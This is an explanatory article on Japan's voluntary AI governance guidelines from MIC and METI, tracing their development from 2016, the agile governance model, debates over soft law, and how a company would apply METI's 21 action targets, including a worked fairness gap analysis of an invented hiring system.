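# Japan's AI guidelines from METI and MIC: the Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles and their merger into one text

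## The principles and MIC guidelines that came first

The Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles are voluntary guidelines for companies that develop or operate artificial intelligence. They describe how a company can organise itself to follow principles such as fairness, safety and transparency. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published them in July 2021 and revised them in January 2022. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) had already issued two guidelines, one for people who develop AI and one for people who use it. In April 2024 the two ministries updated the three texts and merged them into the AI Guidelines for Business.

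Both ministries had good reason to take up AI. MIC is responsible for telecommunications and approached AI through networks. Its officials worked with the idea of "AI networking", in which AI systems connect to the internet and to one another, so that their services cross borders and a fault in one system can spread to the others. METI is responsible for industry and trade, including the companies that build AI or put it into their products. Iino (2024), an official in METI's information economy division, presented the merged guidelines for the ministry in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*. Both policy areas were also involved when the Group of Seven (G7) countries discussed AI. They first took up AI principles in 2016 at a meeting of ministers for information and communication technology, and returned to AI in 2017 at a meeting that included industry ministers.

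### The 2017 draft for developers

MIC acted before METI. Two weeks before Japan hosted the 2016 G7 meeting in Takamatsu, The Japan Times (2016) reported that the government would propose eight principles for AI research, including respect for human dignity and protection of privacy. Japan's handout, MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, cited the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) guidelines on privacy and security as a precedent. The other countries agreed to pursue the idea as a non-binding framework, according to *Towards AI Network Society*, a presentation by MIC official Tsuchiya (2018).

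In October 2016 MIC set up an expert advisory body, the Conference toward AI Network Society (the Conference), to work on it. Osamu Sudo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the Conference. MIC's membership list (2017) includes many academics, as well as the president of Hitachi, the chairman of Fujitsu, the president of Microsoft Japan, a policy director from Google and the secretary general of a national federation of women's groups.

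The Conference's first product came out on 28 July 2017 with its annual report, as MIC's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) announced. This was the Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions, which contains nine principles for developers and a commentary on them. In outline, following the OECD's *AI R&D GUIDELINES*, the principles are:

- collaboration: systems should be able to connect and work with one another;
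- transparency: people should be able to check what goes into a system and what comes out, and to get its judgments explained;
- controllability: people should be able to keep a system under control;
- safety: a system should not injure anyone or damage property, for instance through machinery that it drives;
- security: systems should be secure;
- privacy: systems should not intrude on the private lives of their users or of outsiders;
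- ethics: developers should respect people's dignity and their freedom to decide for themselves;
- user assistance: systems should help their users and, where appropriate, leave them a choice;
- accountability: developers should try to answer for their work to users and others with a stake in it.

The official wording is milder than this outline. Seven of the nine principles require developers only to "pay attention" to the matter or take it "into consideration", and none of them contains a threshold or a pass/fail test for systems.

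MIC wanted the draft as a paper to present at the G7 and the OECD. Tsuchiya reasoned that AI services reach users across borders through networks, so guidelines would help most if many countries shared them. The title therefore includes the words "draft" and "for international discussions", and MIC was still calling the text a draft in 2020. G7 ministers mentioned the Conference's work in an annex to their declaration at Turin in September 2017, and the OECD held a conference on AI with MIC in Paris a month later. Japanese experts then presented the draft to the OECD group that prepared the OECD's own AI recommendation of May 2019. The Conference credited Japan with a major contribution to that recommendation. It was assessing its own work, but transparency, safety and accountability do appear in both texts.

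### Industry's objections, and soft law

Before finishing the draft, MIC published the notice *意見募集について*, which asked for public comments on an outline of the issues by 31 January 2017. The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business association, submitted its views on the last day. It warned that encouraging developers to disclose information and promoting third-party certification "may discourage developers and impede innovations". JANE wanted privacy handled at end use instead of during development. It also wanted MIC to clarify how AI differs from existing information systems, since otherwise almost any software might fall under the guidelines.

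The last complaint, which other respondents shared, led MIC to add a definition of AI. MIC had planned to leave the term undefined because researchers do not agree on a definition. In its replies to the main comments, *整理した論点に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方*, it reported a request for one to keep the guidelines from discouraging software development. "AI" in the guidelines covers AI software and AI systems. AI software is software that can change its own outputs or programs during use by learning from data, information or knowledge. An AI system is any system with such software as a component, for example a robot or a cloud service. MIC also directed the principles at developers of whole systems, after a respondent pointed out that nobody can guarantee safety or controllability at the level of the software alone. One of the draft's five basic philosophies is to avoid placing an excessive burden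 on developers. This fits JANE's concern, though the idea may well predate the letter.

MIC was firmer later, when a respondent to the Conference's draft report argued that general-purpose AI was so remote that covering it could only restrict the freedom of research. MIC's second set of replies, *報告書２０１７（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方*, kept general-purpose AI in the definition. MIC explained that the definition mainly concerned the specialised AI then in use, but should also be able to cover whatever rapid progress produced. With hindsight that was the better decision, because a definition limited to the single-purpose systems of 2017 would have missed the general-purpose models that became common a few years later.

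All the Japanese guidelines in this history are soft law, meaning guidance that is not legally binding but is intended to influence conduct. Companies are not fined for ignoring it, but existing statutes, such as the one on personal information, still apply. The Conference expected soft law to work through the market. Companies would take precautions voluntarily, consumers would come to trust their services, demand would grow, and AI would spread.

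In a 2018 consultation, one business respondent opposed ad hoc soft law as unpredictable and bad for investment, and asked for properly designed legislation if the government meant to regulate at all. MIC replied that AI was at an early stage and that statutes might cause developers and users to hold back, so shared best practices and non-binding guidelines were the right way to build a consensus. The respondent still had a point, because a company that follows soft law fully gets no assurance that it has done enough.

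### The Social Principles of March 2019

While MIC worked on developers and users, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, took up the wider question of what society as a whole should do about AI. The government adopted the result, the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, on 29 March 2019. Sudo chaired this council too. The document starts from three values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and derives seven principles from them:

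1. Human-centric: AI must not infringe fundamental human rights, and people must decide for themselves how to use it.
2. Education and literacy: everyone should have the chance to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science.
3. Privacy protection: the more sensitive the personal data, the more care it needs.
4. Ensuring security: society should weigh benefits against risks and avoid depending on one or a few types of AI.
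5. Fair competition: no country or company should use a dominant position to collect data unfairly.
6. Fairness, accountability and transparency: AI should not lead to unjustified discrimination, and people should get explanations suited to the situation.
7. Innovation: government, universities and companies should work together, and the government should remove regulatory obstacles.

Much of this is work for the state, because no company can reform the school curriculum or rewrite regulations. The document says its principles are above all for "state legislative and administrative bodies".

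Its definition of AI is also far broader than MIC's. *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), a submission from the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks, had objected that the term lumps different things together. It argued that if "AI" was to mean intelligent information systems in general, each discussion had to specify which systems it was about, because the conclusions would differ greatly between them. The council instead judged a stricter definition inappropriate for the time being and treated AI as "highly complex information systems in general". That breadth is probably harmless in a statement of national values, but it gives an engineer very little help in working out whether a particular product is covered.

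Only section 4.2, which is two paragraphs long, deals with companies. It says that developers and business operators "should establish and comply with" their own AI development and utilization principles, based on the social principles. The section doesn't cover what those principles should contain or how a company would check that it was complying. Its second paragraph is about the need for a quick international consensus in a non-binding framework.

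### The 2019 guidelines for users

MIC was already working on part of a template. A year after the draft for developers, the Conference's *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018) had argued for a companion text. An AI system may keep learning after its developer hands it over, so its behaviour depends partly on the people who run it and the data they feed it, which principles for developers alone would not cover. The AI Utilization Guidelines followed on 9 August 2019. The Conference's *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019) quoted the task that the Social Principles had set for companies, said that "practical guidance" was needed, and offered the new guidelines as a reference for businesses writing their own principles.

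"Users" here include AI service providers, which offer AI services to others as a business, and end users, who are either business users or consumers. In one of the Conference's examples, a taxi company that runs self-driving cars is a service provider, its passengers are end users, and a pedestrian whom a car might hit is a third party. A bank that screens loan applications with AI is a business user. The commentary is mainly for service providers, business users and those who supply data, and includes notes for consumers as a reference.

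Six of the ten principles carry over from 2017: collaboration, safety, security, privacy, transparency and accountability. A seventh, human dignity and individual autonomy, is the old principle of ethics renamed. Proper utilization, data quality and fairness are new. The list omits controllability and user assistance, which are mostly matters of design. According to the Conference's Japanese draft, *ＡＩ利活用ガイドライン* (2019), users choose the principles that matter for their purpose and social context, consult the commentary on each, and decide for themselves which measures to take and how far to take them.

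The transparency principle is almost word for word the one from 2017, but it is now addressed to service providers and business users. They should pay attention to whether inputs and outputs can be verified and whether judgments can be explained. The commentary divides this into three points. First, they should log the system's inputs and outputs, after considering what the logs are for and how often to record. Second, where AI could seriously affect someone's rights or interests, they should work out what kind of explanation people need and take steps to provide it. Third, public bodies should be able to explain AI judgments because the rule of law and due process require it. According to a footnote, the principle does not call for disclosure of algorithms, source code or training data.

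For the bank, this would mean recording each application and the system's decision, and finding out what a rejected applicant would want explained. The bank would still decide how long to keep the records and how detailed an explanation to give. The Conference's overview lists trade-offs: more logging raises expenses and worries about security and privacy, and stronger privacy protection can make a system less accurate by removing informative data.

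The advice on fairness is more concrete. Service providers should make sure that training data are representative, remove biases from the data and the labelling, and state what has to be fair before designing an algorithm to meet that requirement. The overview applies this to a system that judges from camera images whether someone may be about to commit a crime. The system's builders should not single out residents of particular districts when they gather data, labellers should keep their personal impressions out of the labels, and a human should take part in the judgment. The Conference noted that several competing definitions of fairness exist but did not choose among them.

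The commentary on human review notes that a person who is supposed to make the final decision may in practice become unable to disagree with the machine. The Conference therefore advised companies to decide in advance which items the person must judge, and to use AI that can give that person an explanation to work from.

These guidelines told companies a good deal about what each principle meant, but gave them less help with deciding who should do the work or how management would find out if nobody did. The Conference saw the problem within a year. For its *Report 2020 (Outline)* (2020), it interviewed companies including Fujitsu, IBM Japan, NTT Data and the start-up ABEJA, and concluded that efforts to write AI principles "have not spread enough". It expected start-ups in particular to hesitate because they lacked staff and money, and it found no case of an outside audit. MIC's shorter summary,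 *The Conference toward AI Network Society 2020 Report (Outline)* (2020), called for checklists based on the principles and for internal governance to ensure that companies carried them out. METI's guidelines took up internal governance a year later.

### Documents up to 2022

The dates come from MIC's and the Conference's own publications and, for METI, from 上河辺, in *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*.

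- April 2016: Japan's proposal to the G7 for AI research and development guidelines (MIC)
- 28 July 2017: Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions (the Conference, MIC)
- 17 July 2018: Draft AI Utilization Principles (the Conference, MIC)
- 29 March 2019: Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (Cabinet Office)
- 9 August 2019: AI Utilization Guidelines (the Conference, MIC)
- 9 July 2021: Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, Ver. 1.0 (METI)
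- 28 January 2022: Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, Ver. 1.1 (METI)

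## Why METI wrote its own guidelines and how they differ from MIC's

METI took up AI as part of a broader effort to work out how to regulate any industry that runs on software. In 2019 it set up a study group on the subject under the economist Noriyuki Yanagawa, with members from universities, law firms and technology companies. The group published three reports between July 2020 and August 2022. A second group of experts applied the same ideas to AI and recommended a voluntary guideline for companies. METI published both that recommendation and the first version of the METI Guidelines on 9 July 2021.

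### From rules to goals

The study group's first report, *Governance Innovation*, starts from the usual way of regulating an industry, in which parliament writes detailed rules, an authority inspects companies periodically, and agencies or courts punish violations. According to METI (2020), this works when society changes slowly, people collect the data and make the decisions, and business stays within national borders. AI and networked sensors weaken all these conditions. Detailed rules go out of date, inspectors cannot keep up with the volume of data, courts struggle to hold any one person liable for a machine's decision, and a national law covers only part of a cross-border service.

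Yanagawa gave two further reasons in his preface. Companies know much more about their own technology than officials do, so officials find it hard to write a suitable rule at the right moment. Japan is also slow to amend its laws, and he thought this might be because lawmakers want to get every law right the first time.

The group therefore proposed replacing rules that prescribe conduct with rules that state a result, such as safety or privacy, and leave the method to companies. Companies, officials and others would together write non-binding guidelines and standards to help firms build products that achieve those results. Gas safety rules illustrate the difference. Plants under Japan's High Pressure Gas Safety Act normally have to shut down once a year for an inspection. Since 2017, plants that meet certain requirements, such as real-time monitoring and an advanced risk management system,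 have been able to run for up to eight years without a shutdown, though they must still carry out the inspections.

Companies in this model have to "comply and explain". The phrase is adapted from "comply or explain" in corporate governance, which lets a company depart from a principle if it gives reasons. METI's group wanted companies to reach the goal and tell the public how they did it. Checks would become stricter as the risk grew, from a self-check to an external audit.

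The group's vice chair, the law professor George Shishido, wrote that it was not "aiming merely for the easing of regulations". He expected civil and criminal law to matter more once detailed industry rules were reduced, and he counted the courts as part of the design.

### Agile governance

The second report, which the group released as a draft in February 2021 and finished that July, gave the model its name. In agile governance, as METI described it, an organisation goes through six steps and keeps repeating them:

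1. Analyse the conditions and risks, including changes in technology, markets and law.
2. Set goals in the light of that analysis.
3. Design a system to reach them. "System" here covers the technology, the organisation around it and the rules that people in it follow.
4. Run the system, monitor it, and tell the people it may affect about its goals, its risks and the remedies open to them.
5. Evaluate whether the system meets the goals, and redesign it if it does not.
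6. Analyse the conditions again, and revise the goals if the changes call for it.

Steps 3 to 5 form an inner loop, and the whole sequence forms an outer one. Suppose the bank that screens loan applications wants to avoid unjustified discrimination. If its evaluation shows that the system rejects one group of applicants without good reason, the bank repeats the inner loop and corrects the data or the model, or has an employee review the rejections. If the public comes to expect a personal explanation of every refusal, the bank needs the outer loop, because its original goal did not include explanations.

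The inner loop is an old idea. The third report, METI's *Agile Governance Update* (2022), compares it to plan-do-check-act, a standard management cycle. The group added a regular review of the goals themselves. It intended governments to work this way too, but gave companies the central role because they build and run the systems.

METI's officials were promoting this theory together with its application to AI. In February 2021 Hiroki Habuka, who led the project on the first report, and his colleague Hirofumi Sugano spoke on both subjects to a study group of the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA, 2021).

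### The expert group on AI

In two national strategies, the government also asked the ministries to discuss forms of AI governance that would help Japanese industry compete and make AI more acceptable to society. METI's expert group had 19 members under Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo. They included people from Panasonic, Microsoft Japan and NTT Data, an insurance manager, several lawyers and the presidents of two consumer organisations.

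The group's report, METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021), sorts AI governance into four layers:

- goals, meaning AI principles such as the Social Principles or those of the OECD;
- horizontal intermediate rules, which apply across industries and may be guidelines, binding regulation or international standards;
- rules for a specific target, such as one use of AI, one sector or the government's own systems;
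- monitoring and enforcement.

The experts thought the high-level principles were nearly settled, since principles around the world were converging. But members of an industry group had tried to turn AI principles into in-house rules and had concluded that they needed practical guidance in between. Experts also pointed out that a company can adopt an AI policy without anyone in it behaving differently. In Japan, one company often supplies the data, another builds the model and a third runs the service, so the three need a common view of how to manage quality. METI had already published guidelines on AI contracts, but these did not deal explicitly with quality management.

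The group chose voluntary guidelines for this middle layer and regarded binding horizontal requirements as "unnecessary at the moment". The European Commission had proposed such requirements in April 2021, with obligations for high-risk systems, but no government had yet adopted any. Fourteen EU member states had called for soft law the year before.

The group based its finding on industry opinion and on the government's effort to teach consumers about AI through a handbook. Neither ground is very strong. Much of the industry opinion came from comments that companies and trade associations had sent to the European Commission, and most businesses will prefer soft law if it is an option. Even so, many of them accepted regulation of high-risk uses in principle, provided that the Commission defined those uses narrowly. The group conceded in the same report that consumer education cannot solve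 the problem alone, because consumers depend on companies for information. In a 2017 survey that the group cited, the most common answer to a question about hopes and fears for robots and AI was that the respondent had no specific image of them yet. The group expected a voluntary guideline to get companies to provide the missing information.

The group accepted that there could be binding rules, but wanted any such rules to cover specific uses, never a technology as such, because the same technology can be used in very different ways. Face recognition that unlocks a phone is easy to understand and switch off, whereas cameras all over a city may watch people who cannot switch them off. The group left cars and medicine to the authorities that already regulated them.

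### Commentary and integration

MIC's guidelines already belonged to the middle layer. The expert group argued for another text by distinguishing between two ways of helping companies follow principles.

In a *commentary approach*, the guideline explains what to watch for under each principle in turn. The group put both of MIC's texts in this category, together with the European Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a set of questions arranged under seven requirements. In an *integration approach*, the guideline works the principles into a company's existing activities. The main example was Singapore's Model Framework, which states its principles briefly and then covers internal governance, the degree of human involvement in decisions, operations management and communication with stakeholders. British guidance on explaining AI decisions is similar, with separate parts for compliance staff,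 technical teams and senior managers.

Following MIC's transparency heading, the bank would go straight to logs and explanations. With an integration approach, it would first decide who assesses the system, who reports problems to the board and who checks that this work is done. Those people would handle logs and explanations as part of their jobs.

The experts had several complaints about lists arranged by principle. Companies find them hard to translate into corporate governance. A firm that is new to AI may feel obliged to deal with every item, and because the lists give little help with judging the size of a risk, it may worry too much and give up on AI. Some items also make no sense for some companies. One question on the European list is whether the system could harm democracy or society at large. A firm that sells AI components to other businesses can hardly answer this, because the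 harm depends on what its customers do.

The distinction is useful but not strict. The 2019 guidelines from MIC (総務省) include an outline of how an organisation typically comes to use AI and a part on when to consider each principle, which already goes some way towards integration. METI even describes its *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* (2022) as "guidelines of guidelines", and they take much of their substance from existing codes and assessment lists in Japan and abroad.

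### The MIC and METI texts compared

| | MIC's guidelines (2017 and 2019) | METI Guidelines (2021 and 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of organisation | Principles: nine for developers, ten for users | Action targets, in the order of the agile governance cycle |
| Definition of AI | Software that can change its outputs or programs during use by learning, and systems that contain it | Systems developed with machine learning; other software if it could replace human decisions in a way users cannot easily see |
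| Roles addressed | Developers (2017); service providers, business users and data providers, with notes for consumers (2019) | Developers, operators and data providers |
| Treatment of risk | Points to consider under each principle; the company decides how far to go | The company weighs possible harm against what its stakeholders would accept |
| Top management | No chapter of its own in the 2019 text | Gives overall direction and leads the work on risks and goals |
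| Legal effect | Not binding | Not binding; following them does not guarantee compliance with the law |

The two definitions agree on most products, but not all. A camera system that learns in the factory and never changes afterwards is plainly AI under METI's definition, but less clearly so under MIC's, which depends on software changing during use.

The two ministries also use the word "user" differently, which adds to the confusion. MIC counts the taxi company with self-driving cars as a user. METI calls it an operator because it is responsible for running the system, and keeps "user" for someone who uses AI without that responsibility. Under METI's definitions, the bank is an operator if it looks after the performance of its screening system, and the METI Guidelines then address it. If it buys scores from an outside service and only reads them, it is a user, and METI has no action targets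 for it. MIC's advice on fairness and human review would still apply.

METI's guidelines treat risk more practically than MIC's. A company first assesses how its systems could benefit or harm people, whether society would accept them, and how experienced its staff are. It may then decide not to build the system, to keep to low-risk areas, or to go ahead and reduce the harm to a level that stakeholders accept. A company that expects only minor harm may skip some of the later steps if it can explain why. That option looks more like the old "comply or explain" approach than the "comply and explain" approach that METI's study group had recommended a year earlier.

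METI also separates top management from "operations", the people who design and run the management system, though it allows that in a small company they may be the same people. MIC's texts don't divide the work this way. The two sets of guidelines are still compatible, since both leave the choice of measures to the company and aim to spread the use of AI as well as limit its harms. A company could use MIC's commentary to learn what fairness requires of its training data, and METI's action targets to make sure someone checks that the data meets those requirements.

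### The argument over voluntary rules

Companies had mixed feelings even about a voluntary text. Some told the expert group that they would have to treat any official list as a de facto obligation, regardless of the note on its legal effect, and that this would raise their administrative costs. The METI Guidelines try to address this concern by separating action targets from practical examples. The action targets are general and apply to every company whose AI could do a certain amount of harm to society. The practical examples are for reference only, and companies may change or ignore them.

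This only partly answers the objection. METI also expects companies to refer to the guidelines when dealing with one another, and the expert group wanted the guidelines to serve as a benchmark of trustworthiness in those dealings. A large customer can therefore demand that a small supplier follow them. Some informal pressure was evidently intended, and without it a voluntary guideline would have little effect on companies that did not already want to behave well.

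The opposite worry is that companies don't have to comply. The expert group admitted that they might lack sufficient incentive to use the guideline, and listed this first among its unresolved issues. As incentives, it suggested publicity or extra points in government procurement for companies that respect AI principles. In one passage, its report recommends that the government objectively evaluate whether companies satisfy the guideline, but later it suggests tracking the guideline's use only loosely, for instance through a survey. The OECD's database entry on the METI Guidelines, *AI Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.1*, lists them as not evaluated.

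In the *Update*, METI argued that because current law punishes companies for breaching specified duties, the safest course for a company is to comply formally and do nothing more. Softer rules had not solved this problem. When METI surveyed companies about Japan's Corporate Governance Code, which asks them to "comply or explain" why they don't, half said they were thinking of complying as far as possible to avoid having to explain, and 28% said they complied only formally, with some measures not yet in place in substance.

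The study group's remedy was a tougher law on accidents. Companies would be strictly liable, without proof of fault, for harm from products whose behaviour is hard to predict. If a company could have foreseen the risk that caused the harm, it would have to pay compensation. If not, prosecutors would defer prosecution as long as the company helped the investigation and promised improvements, and a company that refused would face heavy fines. Insurance and public funds would help to compensate victims. The expert group on AI left liability for later discussion, and the METI Guidelines could not have created it anyway. Companies thus got the freedom that agile governance promised without the liability that was supposed to keep them careful. This seems the most serious criticism of METI's choice, and it follows from METI's own theory.

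Another weakness is that, in the outer loop, a company that fails to meet its goals could lower them and call this agile. The *Update* partly answers this by placing goals in a hierarchy. Those at the top, such as constitutional values, change slowly, and only the detailed ones below them change fast. Companies must also disclose their goals and how they try to reach them, so that outsiders can object. But disclosure under the METI Guidelines is voluntary too, and the *Update* notes that customers often cannot tell how a company processes their data or how good its service is.

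Fixed rules can sometimes keep up with technology. By March 2020 Japan had amended its road traffic and vehicle laws and issued safety standards for cars that drive themselves in limited conditions, and in June a United Nations forum finalised international rules for automated lane keeping in slow motorway traffic. Both sets of rules are detailed and binding, and they came early in the life of the technology. METI's study group allowed for such cases, and mentioned nuclear power as a field where extreme risk may justify detailed regulation. The argument that rules cannot keep up is much stronger against a single statute for all uses of AI, because lawmakers would have to foresee far more. Japan's cross-industry guidance has remained voluntary. According to the OECD's *AI原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.1*, the 31 March 2026 version of the AI Guidelines for Business still relies on companies to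 recognise risks and take countermeasures voluntarily.

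## How a company applies the METI Guidelines

The METI Guidelines contain 21 action targets, arranged in the order of the agile governance cycle. After each target, METI describes hypothetical companies carrying it out, some of which make mistakes first. An appendix lists 43 questions that help a company compare a particular AI system with its goals. While preparing the text, METI's staff interviewed 21 companies and organisations, including Hitachi, Sony and Mercari.

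### Who and what the guidelines cover

The targets apply to developers, operators and data providers, and one company may have several of these roles. A company that retrains a system to maintain its performance also counts as a developer. Six targets cover data providers, and the rest apply only to developers and operators.

The guidelines cover machine learning systems, including machines that contain such software. They also mention other software that could replace human decisions. In the public consultation on Ver. 1.0, one respondent warned that this could extend the guidelines to every kind of technology. METI answered that the guidelines might be useful in such cases, but that the passage did not widen their scope.

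### What changed in Ver. 1.1

The consultation ran from July to September 2021 and drew 12 submissions. METI's *「AI 原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2022) lists 60 points with the ministry's replies. The resulting changes were modest:

- The definitions of developer and operator now include the words "as a business". Respondents had complained that the categories overlooked researchers and open-source programmers.
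- Companies should respect fair competition when they share information (target 3-3).
- Non-governmental organisations and labour unions join the list of outsiders whose opinions a company might seek (5-2).
- A company's AI goals may include a benefit, such as greater inclusion, as well as the prevention of harm.
- METI deleted a diagram of AI proficiency because a respondent thought readers might take it to mean that skilled companies stray from the principles more often.
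- In Ver. 1.0, METI had reported a common view that learning from past incidents was "the only way" to deal with AI's harms. Ver. 1.1 calls it an effective way in most cases.

METI turned down larger requests. One respondent wanted third parties to monitor and certify companies. The respondent also wanted the text to say that it was not legally binding "at present", but METI kept the original sentence.

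In another submission, *「AI 原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0」に関する意見* (2021), the electronics industry association JEITA supported the guidelines but found the definition of a user hard to follow. It asked who would be the operator and who would be the user of a job interview system, for example. METI answered with the example of a translation system instead. The company that builds the system is the developer, the company that supplies it to clients is the operator, and anyone who only uses it is a user, even a company that bought it for internal use.

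Under METI's reply, a company that buys a hiring system for its own personnel department might be only a user with no action targets, like the bank that only reads scores from an outside service, even though the company's decisions matter a great deal to applicants. The definition in the guidelines is wider than the reply, since it allows a company that buys a system for itself to be an operator.

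### The 21 action targets

| Target | What the company should do | May it decline? |
|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | Understand the benefits and harms its AI may bring, and keep top management informed | |
| 1-2 | Find out how far society accepts such systems, before full launch and again later | |
| 1-3 | Assess its own AI proficiency | Yes, if it expects only minor harm |
| 2-1 | Consider setting AI goals based on the Social Principles | Yes, if it expects only minor harm |
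| 3-1 | Carry out gap analysis and reconsider systems that do unacceptable harm | |
| 3-1-1 | Adopt the industry's standard gap analysis, if there is one | |
| 3-1-2 | Tell users about possible gaps and give them a contact point (operators) | |
| 3-1-3 | Describe where data came from and how people collected and labelled it (data providers) | |
| 3-2 | Teach managers and staff about AI and its ethics | |
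| 3-3 | Share information needed to solve problems that one company or department cannot solve alone | |
| 3-3-1 | Keep track of what information companies share with one another | |
| 3-3-2 | Regularly collect news of rules, good practice and incidents, and exchange views | |
| 3-4 | Spare users trouble by preventing incidents and responding early | |
| 3-4-1 | Divide the work of dealing with AI's uncertainties among the companies involved | |
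| 3-4-2 | Consider preparing and rehearsing a response to incidents | |
| 4-1 | Keep records that explain how the management system is working | |
| 4-2 | Monitor each AI system and record the results | |
| 4-3 | Consider publishing information about its AI governance | Yes, after considering it |
| 5-1 | Have independent people check the management system | |
| 5-2 | Consider asking outsiders for their opinions | Yes, after considering it |
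| 6-1 | Repeat targets 1-1 to 1-3 when needed | |

A company that declines one of the four marked targets should be ready to explain why. For target 1-3, METI told a respondent that this means being able to give the reason when a stakeholder asks. The company need not disclose anything that its reasonable internal rules keep confidential. Another respondent asked for examples of harm minor enough to justify having no goals. METI gave none because it thought companies knew their own circumstances better. The company therefore judges whether the harm is minor, and outsiders may not learn of the decision unless they ask.

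### Analysis and goals

For target 1-1, one hypothetical company looks for past incidents involving systems like its own. It can use the AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI released in 2020. The database held more than 1,000 entries when METI wrote the guidelines. METI warned that public collections will be incomplete because companies tend not to disclose their near misses.

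For target 1-2, another company reads consumer surveys and sorts possible uses of AI into four groups: uses that people are very unlikely to accept however the company explains them, uses they will probably accept if it actively explains them, uses that need only occasional explanation, and uses that are unlikely to harm consumers.

AI proficiency (1-3) means how ready a company is to develop or operate AI. It depends on the company's experience, how many people work on AI, and what they know about the technology and its ethics. One of METI's hypothetical operators had outsourced development and assumed that its own proficiency didn't matter. User complaints increased, and the systems did not work as the operator had expected. The operator's staff had not known enough about AI to discuss their needs properly with the developer. The operator now assesses itself with a checklist from Keidanren,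 Japan's main business federation.

The company then considers its goals (2-1). It can write its own or adopt the seven Social Principles as they stand. In one example, a group of largely independent businesses cannot yet agree on common goals, so it trains its staff and collects cases from each business in the meantime. METI considers the process of reaching agreement valuable in itself. Even a company with no goals should take the later steps "as needed".

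### Gap analysis on an invented hiring system

Target 3-1 is central to the METI Guidelines. The company looks for differences between an AI system and the company's goals. If a difference could harm someone, the company judges whether the harm is acceptable, considering how severe it is, how many people it affects and how often it occurs. If the harm is unacceptable, the company reconsiders how to build or run the system. The company should include people who don't work directly on the system in this review and build the review into suitable stages, from design to after launch.

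In an invented example, a company has built its own system to screen job applications, and one of its goals is to avoid unjustified discrimination. In one recruitment round, the system shortlists 360 of 1,200 applicants in group A, or 30%, and 144 of 800 in group B, or 18%. Group B's rate is 0.6 times group A's. At group A's rate, the system would have shortlisted 240 people from group B, 96 more than it did.

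Whether this is a gap depends on the measure and threshold that the company has chosen. Suppose it compares shortlisting rates and wants a ratio of at least 0.8. The system then falls short, and the company goes through METI's three factors:

- Severity: a rejected applicant loses the chance of a job, which is serious.
- Scope: 96 fewer people reached the shortlist, and all 800 in group B faced a system that favoured the other group.
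- Frequency: the harm recurs in every round. Four similar rounds a year would make the shortfall 384.

The company decides that the harm is unacceptable and turns to the fairness questions in the appendix. METI suggests starting before development, by checking whether similar systems have caused discrimination and whether some of the people concerned already face bias. Later questions cover whether the training set contains far fewer examples of one group and whether it could reproduce past discrimination. Developers should avoid data that would entrench discrimination, even if the remaining data match the real world less closely. They should also change one attribute at a time and see how much the result changes. METI also recommends making the development team as diverse as possible and discussing the results with the operator.

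Even with the group label removed from the data, a model may still infer a person's group. METI's expert group discussed such a case with the software company DataRobot Japan in November 2021, according to the minutes in Mizuho Research & Technologies' *調査報告書* (2022), prepared for the ministry. The group heard that most people with doctorates in Japan are men, so a model can use "doctorate" to predict an applicant's sex. The remedy was to record "four-year university graduate" instead, which made the model somewhat less accurate.

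Suppose the invented company makes such a change, and the system then shortlists 28% of group A and 25% of group B. The ratio rises to 0.89, which meets the threshold. The company records the result and keeps monitoring the rates.

The figures could be quite different with another measure. If the company can interview only 504 people, the number shortlisted in the first round, equal rates would mean shortlisting 25.2% of each group, and group B would have gained about 58 places instead of 96. Or suppose that 480 applicants in group A and 192 in group B were qualified, including everyone on the original shortlist. The system would then have shortlisted 75% of the qualified people in each group. A company that measured fairness this way would find no gap, though it would still have to ask whether its idea of "qualified" was fair.

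METI lets each company choose its own measure of fairness. The appendix asks whether the developer has, "where possible", selected a suitable index of fairness and assessed what range society would accept. It sets no figure, so a company with a threshold of 0.5 could have passed the original system. A participant at the November meeting asked whether companies should define fairness for themselves, or whether this needed social agreement and a body of past cases. According to Mizuho's record, the speaker replied that companies must remove bias over things people cannot change, such as sex or race. Home address was harder, because an employer might prefer people who live nearby to save on travel costs. The speaker suggested that guidelines set out about three levels, ranging from bias that every company must remove to matters each company can judge for itself. Ver. 1.1 came out nearly three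 months later without these levels. They would have improved it, because at present a company can choose its measure after seeing which one makes its system look fair.

### Why a gap alone is no reason to stop

METI warns in target 3-1 that it "would not be appropriate" to stop developing or providing AI simply because of a gap. Gap analysis is meant to be a starting point for improvement. This is reasonable because almost every system will fall short of broad principles somewhere, and the shortfall may be harmless. Staff would also have a strong reason not to look for gaps if any gap could end their project.

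METI is much less clear about when a company should stop. If the harm is unacceptable, the company has to reconsider the system, but the target doesn't require the company to suspend it in the meantime. In one practical example, an ethics committee reviews every project, but nobody has an explicit veto. The committee only advises the project team to think again, and if the team's answer is unsatisfactory, the AI governance officer raises the matter with the executive in charge.

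One question in the appendix is whether people can switch to a process without AI if something goes wrong. The hiring company could have its staff read every application until the repaired system passes. When the expert group discussed hiring, an association for personnel technology wanted as much human involvement as possible, because applicants have no say in the decision and nobody can rule out bias.

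It also helps to identify risks early. One of METI's imaginary developers did not notice a risk in how its customer would operate a system until late in the project. It had to redesign the system and pay part of the cost, although its contracts normally made the operator responsible for accidents. It now shares its gap analysis with customers early, which has also made negotiations easier.

### Training, sharing information and preparing for incidents

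The other targets in group 3 mostly support gap analysis. For training (3-2), a small company can rely on outside courses. One large company in the examples has all its employees take an online ethics course of about an hour, built around the company's own AI systems.

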